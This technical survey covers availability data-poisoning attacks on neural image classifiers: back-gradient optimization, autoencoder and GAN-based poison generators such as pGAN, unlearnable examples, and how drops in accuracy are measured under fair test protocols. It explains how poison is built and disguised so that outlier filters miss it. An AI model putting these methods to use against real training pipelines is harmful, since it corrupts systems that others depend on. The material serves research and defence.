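# Generator-based, game-theoretic and gradient-canceling availability attacks on neural networks

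## The attack problem and how damage is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker who cannot alter the model directly adds crafted examples to its training set so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that these examples usually enter through open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors, and that such collections are too large for anyone to realistically inspect every item.

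An availability attack is poisoning that aims to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. Many papers call it indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. The term comes from computer security, where an attack on availability stops people from using a service. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, traces the idea to attacks on worm detectors in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. The spam attackers filled junk mail with many words from ordinary correspondence, so a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. The few poisoning cases NIST lists outside the laboratory involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from user input after release. Attacks on deep image classifiers, the subject of this report, have so far been carried out only in experiments.

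Targeted and backdoor attacks, by contrast, preserve overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the model misclassifies a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. In a backdoor attack, the model assigns the attacker's label to any input containing a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and classifies other inputs correctly. The attacker therefore has to add the trigger to training images and later to the inputs they want misclassified.

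Targeted, backdoor and availability attacks have different measures of success. A targeted attack is measured by its success rate on chosen test images. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports a rate of 97.5% for ten easy images with poison equal to 0.25% of the data, and 72.5% for ten hard ones even at 5%. An attack that changes the prediction for one chosen image in a test set of 10,000 is a complete success by that measure, but lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For backdoors, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack's success rate on inputs that carry the trigger. An availability attack is measured only by its effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues point out that deep networks have enough capacity to memorize odd examples without doing worse on ordinary ones. This helps backdoor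 attacks but hinders availability attacks, since the network may memorize the poison without losing accuracy.

### Training as minimization

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, has about eleven million. Given an image, the classifier returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function turns that output into a penalty. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The training loss is the average loss over the training set.

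The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. It ends roughly where the gradient is close to zero and no small change to the weights lowers the loss further.

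The training loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. Training settles where these gradients sum to zero. A poisoned example can affect training only by adding its own gradient to that sum.

### The bilevel problem

Write T for the clean training set, P for the poison, V for a clean validation set that the attacker keeps aside, w for the weights, and L(D, w) for the average loss of weights w on a dataset D. The attacker's problem is then:

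choose P to maximize L(V, w\*), where w\* is the w that minimizes L(T ∪ P, w)

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) poses the attack in this form, with a cap on the size of P. This is a bilevel problem because the objective of the outer optimization (the attacker's) depends on the solution of an inner one (the victim's training). The victim is whoever trains on the mixture, or the model that results. The attacker measures loss on clean data only, because a high loss on T ∪ P could come entirely from misclassified poisoned images even if the model classifies every clean image correctly.

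The validation loss L(V, w) depends only on the validation images V and the weights w, so the poison affects it only through the weights that training returns. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the poisoned pixels is zero, and an attacker cannot increase the loss by following this gradient.

A model with a single weight w illustrates this. It predicts w for every example and is trained with squared error, so training returns the average of the training targets. If the clean targets average 0 and the attacker adds examples with target 10 until they make up 2.9% of the set, the trained weight moves from 0 to 0.29. Raising the poison target to 20 moves the weight to 0.58 and increases the validation loss, which depends on the poison only through w.

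By the chain rule, the true effect of the poison on the validation loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights multiplied by the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the poison. The gradient is easy to compute, but the derivative is a matrix with more than 30 trillion entries for ResNet-18 and 1,050 poisoned color images of 32 by 32 pixels. Total gradient descent ascent, an attack from 2022, differentiates through the victim's training without constructing this matrix.

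With simpler models, an equation can replace the inner problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attack a two-class model that has one weight per input feature and a penalty on large weights. Its training loss has a single minimum, which is the only point where the gradient is zero, so they replace training with the condition that the gradient is zero. To compute the gradient, each example's features, clean or poisoned, are multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label, and the results are summed and added to a fixed multiple of the weights. The attacker then searches over poison and weights together, subject to this condition. Even for this model, proving that an attack is optimal remained hard. A deep network's loss has many points with zero gradient, and which one training reaches depends on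 the random starting weights and the order of the data, so the condition no longer determines the victim's trained weights.

### Adding, replacing, perturbing

Papers on availability attacks often use the same name for three different powers over the training set. An attacker may add poisoned points and leave the clean data intact, as in the bilevel problem above. An attacker may instead replace clean points with poisoned ones, or slightly perturb every image before training.

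Adding points is the weakest of these powers and the most plausible for an outsider, because someone who posts images on the web for a scraper to collect can add to a dataset but cannot delete from it. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) match their setting to what learning theorists call malicious noise, where the adversary only adds points. Under "nasty noise", the adversary may also remove points, including the most useful ones.

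Perturbing every training example requires access to the victim's entire database, which is an odd assumption for an attack. The method makes more sense as protection, when the owner of some photographs alters them before release so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples. The terms for attack and protection overlap, and in 2022 Lu and colleagues listed a paper titled *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* among the work on unlearnable examples.

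The same 2022 paper tested both kinds of attack with error-minimizing noise, a well-known recipe for unlearnable examples. The tests used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the noise covered all of the training images, test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 19.93%. When it covered 80% of them and the rest stayed clean, accuracy was still 86.85%. Adding noisy images equal to 3% of an intact training set gave an accuracy of 94.76%, a loss of 0.19 points. A drop to 20% accuracy when every image is modified therefore does not indicate what an attacker can do by adding a few percent. A modest amount of clean data prevents most of the damage, and an attacker who can only add data cannot remove the clean data.

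### What the attacker knows

For availability attacks Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the training data, the test data, the victim's model and the training procedure.
- In a training-only attack, the attacker has all of this except the test data.
- In a training-data-only attack, the attacker has the training data and knows nothing about the model. Label flipping, which adds copies of training images with wrong labels, needs no more than this.

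NIST uses the broader terms white-box for full knowledge of the system, black-box for little or none, and gray-box for anything in between. A training-only attack is effectively white-box, since the attacker knows the architecture and even the training settings. Most of the widely quoted attacks on deep networks assume this level of knowledge, so their figures are better read as worst-case estimates than as forecasts. An attacker without this access can train a surrogate model, make the poison against that, and hope the damage carries over to the victim's model.

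In a clean-label attack, each poisoned point keeps the label of the image it was made from, so a poisoned picture of a frog is still labeled "frog". As an example of attackers who don't control the labels, NIST gives malware collections, where attackers can submit files but outside antivirus tools assign the labels.

### Budget, share and accuracy drop

The poison budget ε is the number of added points divided by the number of clean training points. The poison share λ is the poisoned fraction of the mixed set on which the victim trains, so λ = ε / (1 + ε). For example, the clean training set may be 42,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

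| Budget ε | Poisoned images added | Share λ of the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,260 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 4,200 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 42,000 | 50% |

The budget and the poisoned share of the training set are nearly equal at small budgets, but confusing them matters at large ones. A budget of 100% leaves half of the training set clean. Unlearnable examples correspond to a poisoned share of 100%, which no finite amount of added data can reach.

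Accuracy drop is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after training on clean and poisoned data, in percentage points. In their 2022 experiments, Lu and colleagues' strongest attack at a budget of 3% reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%, a drop of 5.54 points. This roughly doubled the model's errors on 10,000 test images, from 505 to 1,059. The relative increase in errors also depends on the starting accuracy. A one-point drop more than doubles the 87 errors of a small network with 99.13% accuracy on MNIST, but adds only about 3% to the errors of a model that starts at 67%.

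The drop can also be compared with the budget, ε. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they would ideally want a drop far larger than ε, which theory suggests is possible in simpler settings. By that standard, a drop of 5.54 points is real but modest for a 3% budget. Large drops, however, tend to reveal the attack. NIST observes that victims can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring ordinary performance metrics.

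### A fair test

Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, plus 10,000 images each for validation and testing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the training images as the attacker's validation set, which leaves 42,000 and 35,000 images for training.

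To test an attack, they first train the model on the clean training set and record its test accuracy. They then run the attack and keep only the poisoned points. Finally, they discard the model, train a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned data with the same settings, and record test accuracy again. In 2023, Lu and colleagues also fixed the random seed across attacks and trained until convergence.

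Retraining from scratch matters because many attacks keep a model in the loop while they shape the poison, and that model can look badly damaged for reasons that don't apply to a real victim. It may have had only a few training steps between changes to the poison, in which case part of its error comes from undertraining. It has also trained on every intermediate version of the poison. A real victim trains a fresh model to the end on only the final version.

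The size of the training set matters as much. In 2022 Lu and colleagues reran two older attacks on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, keeping the budget at 3% and varying the number of training images. Both attacks became weaker as the set grew. Much of the earlier work had used small training sets. One attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, used 100 images, and one of the first attacks on neural networks used 1,000. Small sets also make it harder to see how much computation an attack needs on larger ones. A 3% budget means 30 poisoned points on a 1,000-image set and 1,260 on the full MNIST split, and many older methods compute their points one at a time.

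Two-class subsets, such as 1 against 7 or dogs against fish, also distort the measured damage. They have only one wrong label and one boundary to move, and some of the attacks designed for them do not extend to ten classes or to neural networks. Results also depend on the choice of small dataset. Costa and colleagues attacked the same type of model on eight two-class datasets and made its predictions worse on most of them, but not all.

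Large budgets also distort the comparison. Earlier papers used budgets of up to 30% and 40%, and at 40% more than a quarter of the mixed training set is poison. The drop at 3% can't be estimated by dividing the drop at 40% by thirteen, because damage does not grow in proportion to the budget. On full datasets, Lu and colleagues found that the drop rises with the budget ε but is much smaller than ε once ε is large.

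Most of the directly comparable figures for these attacks on deep networks come from the two papers by Lu, Kamath and Yu at the University of Waterloo. In each paper, their own new attack does best. The shared protocol makes their numbers far easier to compare than earlier results, but the numbers still depend on one group's code and on how that group tuned the competing attacks.

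## Autoencoders that generate poison, 2017 to 2019

By 2017, researchers could poison simple classifiers by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each poisoned point slightly in the direction that raised the validation loss. They could not do this to neural networks because computing the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the poison took too much computation.

If the training loss has a single minimum, this derivative follows from the condition that the gradient is zero there. Changing a poisoned pixel makes the gradient slightly nonzero, and the weights have to shift until it is zero again. For a poisoned image x and trained weights w\*, the result is:

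effect of x on the validation loss = −M H⁻¹ g

The vector g is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. M and the Hessian H contain second derivatives of the training loss. Each entry of M gives how fast the gradient for one weight changes as one pixel of x changes, and each entry of H gives how fast that gradient changes as a weight changes.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so even a small network with 450,000 weights has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. The time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The conjugate gradient method solves for H⁻¹g by successive approximation, without building the matrix. It needs only products of H with a vector, and the attacker can get each of these from the difference between two ordinary gradients. But the formula is accurate only where the gradient is very close to zero,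 and people often stop training a neural network before that point.

### Differentiating through training steps

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that training reach the minimum. The back-gradient attack trains the model for a fixed number of gradient descent steps, T, and differentiates through them. The poisoned image contributes to the gradient at every step, so it affects the final weights through all T steps. The attack adds up these effects by applying the chain rule from the last step back to the first.

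The attack recomputes the weights from each training step during the backward pass, whereas standard backpropagation would have to store all T copies. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so adding that multiple back recovers the earlier weights. The published pseudocode uses the gradient at the later weights, but training used the gradient at the earlier ones, so with plain gradient descent the recovery is approximate and relies on small steps. At each backward step the attack also updates the estimated effect of the poisoned pixels on the validation loss, again using only products of second derivatives with a vector. The computation needed for one gradient therefore grows in proportion to T.

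The one-weight model described earlier shows how much accuracy this shortcut loses. Poison made up 2.9% of that model's training set, so the fully trained weight rises by 0.029 for every unit added to the poison's target. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Differentiating through 60 steps gives 0.0289, which is almost exact, but ten steps give 0.019 and a single step gives 0.0029. Using too few steps therefore understates the effect, though the sign is still right. In a deep network, where the weights interact, it may also get the direction wrong.

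To make one poisoned point, the attacker copies a training image, changes its label, and trains the model for T steps with that image in the training set. The attacker then computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the image's pixels, moves the pixels a short step along it, and clips them to the allowed range. The attacker repeats this process, keeping the new label fixed, until the validation loss stops rising. To make several points, the attacker optimizes each in turn while holding the others constant, and may go over all of them more than once.

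In the main MNIST experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked ten-class logistic regression with T set to 60. They used 1,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Adding up to 60 poisoned images, just under 6% of the combined training set, nearly doubled the test error, while random label flips raised it much less. A variant of the attack aimed to make the model classify 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from roughly 20% to 50%, while the error on other digits rose little.

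They also attacked small neural networks on spam and ransomware detection, using 100 training examples. With about 15% of the spam training data poisoned, a network with ten hidden units reached an error of up to 25%, compared with 30% for the linear models.

The attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues was the first to target all the layers of a deep network without a surrogate model, but only one experiment tested it on a deep network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. The experiment used 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and ten poisoned images. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. In the same set-up, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, against 2.1% with random label flips. The poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and the poison made for the convolutional network raised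 the error of logistic regression about as much as random flips did. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned, and left a systematic study for later.

The attack also remained slow. Every change to a single image requires T training steps forward and T back, and the attacker has to repeat this for each image. This is manageable with 60 poisoned images, but much less manageable with 1,260, which is a 3% budget on the full MNIST split. When Lu and colleagues re-ran the attack in this setting in 2022, it reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points.

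### Replacing the pixels with a generator

An attacker can optimize the weights of a network that outputs poisoned images, instead of optimizing the pixels of each image. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) built such a generator to speed up an attack they called the direct gradient method.

Both attacks assume a victim that has already finished training and keeps learning from new data, as a speech recognizer on a phone might. The attacker knows the network's structure and exact weights, and inserts an image with a label the attacker chose. The victim takes a gradient step on that image, and the attacker measures how much the loss on a group of clean images has risen.

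To improve the image, the attacker needs the derivative of that loss with respect to the poisoned pixels. This again involves mixed second derivatives like those in M, which Yang and colleagues considered too difficult to compute with an explicit formula or by backpropagation. The direct gradient method instead estimates the derivative numerically. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, injects the altered image, measures the loss on the clean images again, and divides the change in loss by the change in the pixel. This takes 784 measurements for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its estimate, and repeats the process.

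The faster method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a more compact internal representation. For MNIST the autoencoder has layers of 784, 200, 200 and 784 units. Yang and colleagues took the arrangement from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator's gradients tell the generator how to improve. Yang and colleagues gave the discriminator's role to the victim, although the victim never judges whether an image looks real. It trains on the generated image, and its loss on clean images then measures the damage. (pGAN, a 2019 attack, uses an ordinary discriminator as well as the victim.)

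The loop runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains the victim on clean data, trains the autoencoder, and chooses a starting image with a wrong label.
2. The victim takes a training step on the current poisoned image.
3. The attacker passes a group of clean images through the updated victim and records their total loss, along with the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of the clean images.
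4. The attacker compares the loss with the previous round's. The difference serves as a reward that weights the gradient, and the attacker updates the generator with the weighted gradient. A round that did less damage counts against the generator.
5. The updated generator outputs a new poisoned image, and the loop returns to step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Yang and colleagues describe this as calculating the second derivative implicitly. But the gradient in step 3 measures how the loss changes with the clean pixels, while the direct method estimates how it changes with the poisoned ones. The generator therefore follows a plausible direction, with the reward as a correction, but is not guaranteed to follow the true gradient.

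They tested both methods with a single poisoned image per attack. The MNIST victim, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, had 96.82% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 victim, a small convolutional network called LeNet, had 71.20%. The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image and the lowest accuracy the victim reached, for three sizes of the clean group used to measure the loss.

| Dataset | Clean images in the group | Time, direct method | Time, generator | Speed-up | Accuracy, direct method | Accuracy, generator |
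|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 345.85 s | 3.88 s | 89.14× | 8.84% | 16.59% |
| MNIST | 100 | 36.18 s | 3.41 s | 10.61× | 9.64% | 17.03% |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.18 s | 3.84 s | 1.09× | 9.67% | 16.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 s | 14.40 s | 239.38× | 20.51% | 20.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 580.70 s | 11.69 s | 49.67× | 20.91% | 20.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259.60 s | 12.56 s | 20.67× | 20.81% | 23.40% |

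At the slowest CIFAR-10 rate, the direct method would need about 42 days to make the 1,050 images of a 3% budget, and the generator would need a little over four hours. But the direct method is an easy baseline because it estimates the gradient one pixel at a time. The back-gradient attack, also from 2017, computes the whole gradient with a few vector products per step. Yang and colleagues did not compare their generator with it, so the 239-fold speed-up is weak evidence of how the generator would compare with a well-implemented gradient attack. With a group of ten clean images on MNIST, the generator was hardly faster than the direct method.

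One image brings a 97% accurate network down to around chance, but this is measured just after the victim has taken a training step on that image alone. Such a step is so disruptive that an unoptimized starting image brought the MNIST victim down to about 70%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a larger scale could reduce the damage. Adding one image to a training set of 42,000 is a budget of about 0.002%, and they did not test whether a victim trained from scratch on that mixture would lose any accuracy. These figures are therefore not comparable to the drops at a 3% budget.

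Yang and colleagues also proposed a way to detect their own attack. During retraining, the victim's owner compares the loss on each new example, which is computed anyway, with a threshold, and counts every loss above it as a warning. Once the warnings exceed a second threshold, the owner checks the model's accuracy on validation data, then either raises an alarm or resets the count. On MNIST, the smallest loss from a poisoned example was clearly above the largest loss from a normal one, so a threshold between them would separate the two completely. This result points against Zhao and colleagues' claim that generative attacks produce realistic poison that is much harder to detect. The poisoned images carry wrong labels, so a well-trained victim will have a high loss on them. Correctly labeled poison might not produce such a gap. The alarm could also come too late if a single image does the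 damage, unless the owner investigates the first warning.

### Bounded noise on every image

An autoencoder can also alter images already in the training set. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained one to output a noise pattern for each clean image, and they added this noise to every training image. The method is clean-label, and the network's last layer limits how much any pixel can change.

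Their example was an organization that has to release data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a useful model from it. They distinguished this from data poisoning, where the attacker may change only a few examples. Their method limits the size of the noise but not the number of images changed, so it makes unlearnable examples.

The generator's weights should maximize a classifier's loss on clean images after the classifier has trained on the noisy ones, which is again a bilevel problem. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged when they alternated between a training step for the classifier on noisy images and an update to the generator to raise the classifier's clean loss. They fixed this with what they call a pseudo-update.

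Training consists of 500 trials, each with two phases. In the first phase, the attacker freezes the generator and trains a new classifier on the noisy images, recording the classifier's weights and the batch of images at every step. In the second phase, the attacker starts from each recorded set of weights in turn, computes the training step the classifier would take on images perturbed by the current generator, and measures the loss on clean images after that step. The attacker then changes the generator to increase this loss and discards the step, which is called the pseudo-update.

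The imagined step is necessary because the noise can't change the clean loss while the weights are held fixed, so the generator has no gradient to follow. The clean loss after the imagined step does provide a gradient, because the noise influences that step. Since the recorded weights stay the same while the generator changes, the two networks no longer react to each other at every step.

Recording every set of weights uses a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues also give a version with two copies of the generator. One copy stays frozen for the whole trial and perturbs the classifier's training images. The other copy changes at every step, using the pseudo-update, and replaces the frozen copy when the trial ends. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where a separate, less frequently updated copy of a network makes training more stable.

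The pseudo-update covers only one training step, whereas the back-gradient attack differentiates through 60 or more. The method compensates by repeating the pseudo-update at every stage of training, from random weights to a trained classifier.

Feng and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. On MNIST, where they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, average test accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.032, it fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. They also used a two-class subset of ImageNet, with 2,600 training and 100 test pictures of birds and jellyfish. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the result varied a lot between runs.

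The MNIST result is far below the 10% that guessing would give, so the classifier had learned a consistently wrong rule. To find the cause, Feng and colleagues gave the trained classifiers only the noise. The classifiers still predicted the correct label of the underlying image for 95.15% of test images on MNIST, 93.00% on ImageNet and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. They had learned to rely on the noise because it was a better guide to the label than the picture, so they failed on clean test images, which lack it. Feng and colleagues could also choose the errors by changing the objective. When they trained the generator to make the classifier read each digit as the next one up, 79.7% of the test predictions followed that rule.

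On MNIST, the noise also ruined larger and smaller convolutional networks, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and a support vector machine. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it damaged several standard families of deep networks. The attacker therefore does not need to know the victim's model, although Zhao and colleagues write that generative attacks typically require this knowledge.

We can't infer from these accuracies or this success across models what a 3% budget could do. The classifier relied on the noise because every training image contained it, and the error-minimizing noise that Lu and colleagues tested lost most of its effect once a fifth of the images stayed clean. Feng and colleagues varied the share of perturbed images in one experiment, but they plotted the results without discussing them, and they replaced clean images with perturbed ones instead of adding perturbed images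 to the clean set.

### What a generator gains, and the untested budgets

A trained generator can poison an image in a single pass, without optimizing each one separately. Feng and colleagues' noise-only test shows that this works on images the generator has never seen, since the noise it made for test images still revealed their labels. The number of variables to optimize also stays the same however many images the attacker poisons, whereas it grows with every image in pixel-by-pixel methods.

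The generator can also coordinate the poisoned points. Feng and colleagues updated their generator on batches of 32 or 64 images, so each weight update changed the noise on all of them at once. An attacker who optimizes images one at a time can only adjust each to the current state of the others. Yang and colleagues' single-image experiments used neither advantage, because they measured the time to produce one point and the effect of that point alone.

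Neither generator paper added a few percent of poison to a full, intact dataset and then trained a new victim from scratch. In Yang and colleagues' training loop, the victim's update uses only the poisoned image, and in Feng and colleagues' loop, the classifier trains only on perturbed images, so neither generator had to counteract the gradient of a large clean training set. The back-gradient attack included the clean data in its training steps, but only for sets of about 1,000 images or fewer.

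## Generative adversarial networks that generate poison, from 2019

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a network that compares generated data with genuine data, so an attacker can use a GAN to disguise poison. Neither autoencoder attack included such a network.

In a GAN, the generator turns random numbers, called noise, into an image, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is genuine. Training the discriminator raises this probability for genuine images and lowers it for generated ones, while training the generator raises it for generated images. If training goes well, the generated images become so similar to genuine ones that the discriminator can do no better than 50% accuracy. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, which makes it possible to generate only images of the digit 5, for example.

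### A classifier as the third network

In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues added a classifier to this pair and called the result pGAN. Muñoz-González had led the work on the 2017 back-gradient attack, which did not limit how the poison could look and tended to produce outliers that a simple filter could remove. The 2019 paper argues that real attackers would want to stay undetected so they could keep poisoning the system.

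The attacker knows the training data, the model and its loss function, and chooses the class that the poison is labeled as, such as 5. If the attacker doesn't know the model, the classifier inside pGAN acts as a surrogate.

Write G for the generator, D for the discriminator, C for the classifier, z for the noise and λ for the poison share of C's training data. The objective combines two quantities:

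V = average of log D(x) over genuine images x of the poisoned class + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the noise

W = −[λ × C's average loss on poisoned images G(z) + (1 − λ) × C's average loss on genuine images of all classes]

The joint problem is then:

minimize over G, and maximize over D and C: α V + (1 − α) W

V is the usual objective of a conditional GAN, and W is the classifier's training loss with its sign reversed. Maximizing W therefore trains the classifier normally on the mixture, while minimizing it over G raises the classifier's loss on the poisoned images. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the generator's training depends on the discriminator versus the classifier.

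In the bilevel problem, the attacker raises the loss on clean validation images after training. In pGAN, the generator learns to cause damage only from the classifier's loss on the poisoned images. This takes little compute because that loss depends directly on the images' pixels, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient without second derivatives. However, the attacker's goal is still a high loss on clean images, which the generator does not optimize directly.

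If an image labeled 5 has a high loss, the classifier probably classifies it as some other digit, such as a 3. Training on that image pushes the classifier to label similar shapes as 5s, which may include some genuine 3s. If the network memorizes the poison instead, it still classifies genuine 3s correctly, and the objective does not penalize that outcome.

One round of training in the MNIST experiments goes as follows:

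1. The attacker generates a batch of poisoned images, draws an equal number of genuine images from the poisoned class, and updates the discriminator to tell them apart. This happens four times.
2. The attacker generates another batch, draws genuine images from all the classes, weights the two losses by λ and 1 − λ, and takes a training step for the classifier. This also happens four times.
3. The attacker generates a last batch and passes it through both networks. The generator takes one step that makes the images look more genuine to the discriminator and raises the classifier's loss on them, in the proportion set by α.

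After 2,000 epochs of training, the attacker keeps the generator and can produce any number of poisoned images from fresh noise. The published pseudocode seems to contain a misprint in the discriminator's step, which uses log D(G(z)) instead of the objective's log(1 − D(G(z))). As printed, the step would train the discriminator to classify poisoned images as genuine.

Deciding when to stop training is harder than in an ordinary GAN. Poison has to differ from genuine data to do damage, so the discriminator's accuracy should stay above 50%, and reaching 50% can't be the sign that training is finished.

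### The weight between damage and disguise

Two hypothetical images show how α works. The discriminator gives an ordinary-looking 5 a 50% probability of being genuine, and the classifier assigns 99% to the label 5. An image labeled 5 but shaped like a 3 gets 10% from the discriminator, and the classifier assigns 30% to the label 5. The generator is trained to minimize α log(1 − D) − (1 − α) λ × loss, where D is the discriminator's probability and the loss is the classifier's, so it favors the image with the lower value. Raising α shifts that preference from the second image toward the first.

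| Setting | Ordinary 5 | 5 shaped like a 3 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.50 | 5 shaped like a 3 |
| α = 0.9, λ = 0.45 | −0.62 | −0.15 | Ordinary 5 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 | Ordinary 5 |

At α = 1 the classifier has no effect, and pGAN becomes a standard conditional GAN that makes realistic, harmless images. At α = 0 the discriminator has no effect, and only the range of pixel values limits the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this second case as a suboptimal approximation of attacks such as back-gradient, which also ignore detection.

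The last row of the table shows why an attacker who expects to supply 3% of the data should not train pGAN with λ = 0.03. The classifier's part of the gradient becomes so small that the generator mostly learns to satisfy the discriminator. In most of their experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues set λ to 0.9 times the frequency of the poisoned class, or about 0.45 with two equal classes, so the generator learned against a classifier that had seen far more poison than the victim would. They also varied this factor from 0.1 to 1, with 20% poison in the victim's training set. Small factors gave weaker attacks, and a factor of 1 did only slightly less damage than 0.9.

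They illustrated α using logistic regression on points in a plane, drawn from two overlapping clouds. At α = 1 the poison matched the cloud whose label it carried. As they lowered α, the poison moved toward the region where the clouds overlapped, and at 0.2 most of the poisoned points still could not be considered outliers. At α = 0 the poison landed far from that region. They then trained a fresh classifier on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones. Poison made at α = 0 was very effective, but poison made with any weight on the discriminator had little effect. They attributed this to the classifier's stability with only two features and two nearly separate classes.

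### Tests on pairs of classes

The main experiments used the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The attacker labeled the poison as 5 or as ankle boot. The generator, discriminator and classifier were fully connected networks, and the victim had the same structure as pGAN's classifier. For each of five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained five generators and tested each in ten runs.

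The victim filtered its data before training. An outlier detector for each class, built from 500 trusted images, measured the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbors among those trusted images. The filter's threshold was set to keep 95% of genuine images.

On MNIST, the attack was strongest at α = 0.1, where poisoning 40% of the training set raised the test error from 2.5% to more than 12%. On Fashion-MNIST the effect was smaller, although the error without poison was higher, at 4.75%. Many of the poisoned clothing images looked like high-top sneakers or low ankle boots. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that some genuine images in the dataset are just as hard to assign to one class.

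These figures come from a setting that greatly helps the attacker. The victim trained on only 500 images per class, and the poison replaced genuine images instead of adding to them. At a share of 40%, 400 of the 500 images labeled 5 were fake. An attacker who could only add images would need a budget of 67% of the clean data to reach the same share, and the 400 real 5s would still be in the training set. In a further test with 20% poison, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Lu and colleagues later saw the same pattern with two older attacks.

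The filter caught few of the poisoned images. With α at 0.1 or more, it rejected a smaller fraction of them than of the genuine images, because the generator avoids the unusual images that every genuine dataset contains. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that generative attacks are hard to detect, although that claim did not hold for the wrongly labeled images from Yang and colleagues' autoencoder. But the rejection rate was also fairly low at α = 0, where there is no discriminator. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s are so alike that even images generated without a discriminator stay close to the genuine 5s. The test on this pair of classes therefore gives little evidence about whether the discriminator is needed.

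### Label flipping as a rival

An attacker who wants a classifier to confuse 3s and 5s could swap their labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN against an undefended victim, but they did not test this because they thought it unfair to compare pGAN with a method that ignores detection. They instead used a less conspicuous form of label flipping, which flips only the images closest to the average image of the other class. With the filter in place, pGAN raised the error more than this restricted flipping did. The flipping increased mistakes in both directions, while pGAN mainly made the victim read 3s as 5s.

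Lu and colleagues' tests on ten-class MNIST with a 3% poisoning budget give some evidence about the unrestricted case. Without any filter, label flipping lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 1.52 points, and pGAN lowered it by 2.52. On the two neural networks, flipping lowered accuracy by 0.05 and 0.01 points, and pGAN by 1.09 and 0.74. Even at a 100% budget, flipping lowered the networks' accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. These results go against the expectation that plain flipping does more harm, at least for a neural network with a full training set. They don't settle the question for small two-class sets, and a more careful attacker could improve on the one fixed rule that Lu and colleagues used to choose the wrong labels.

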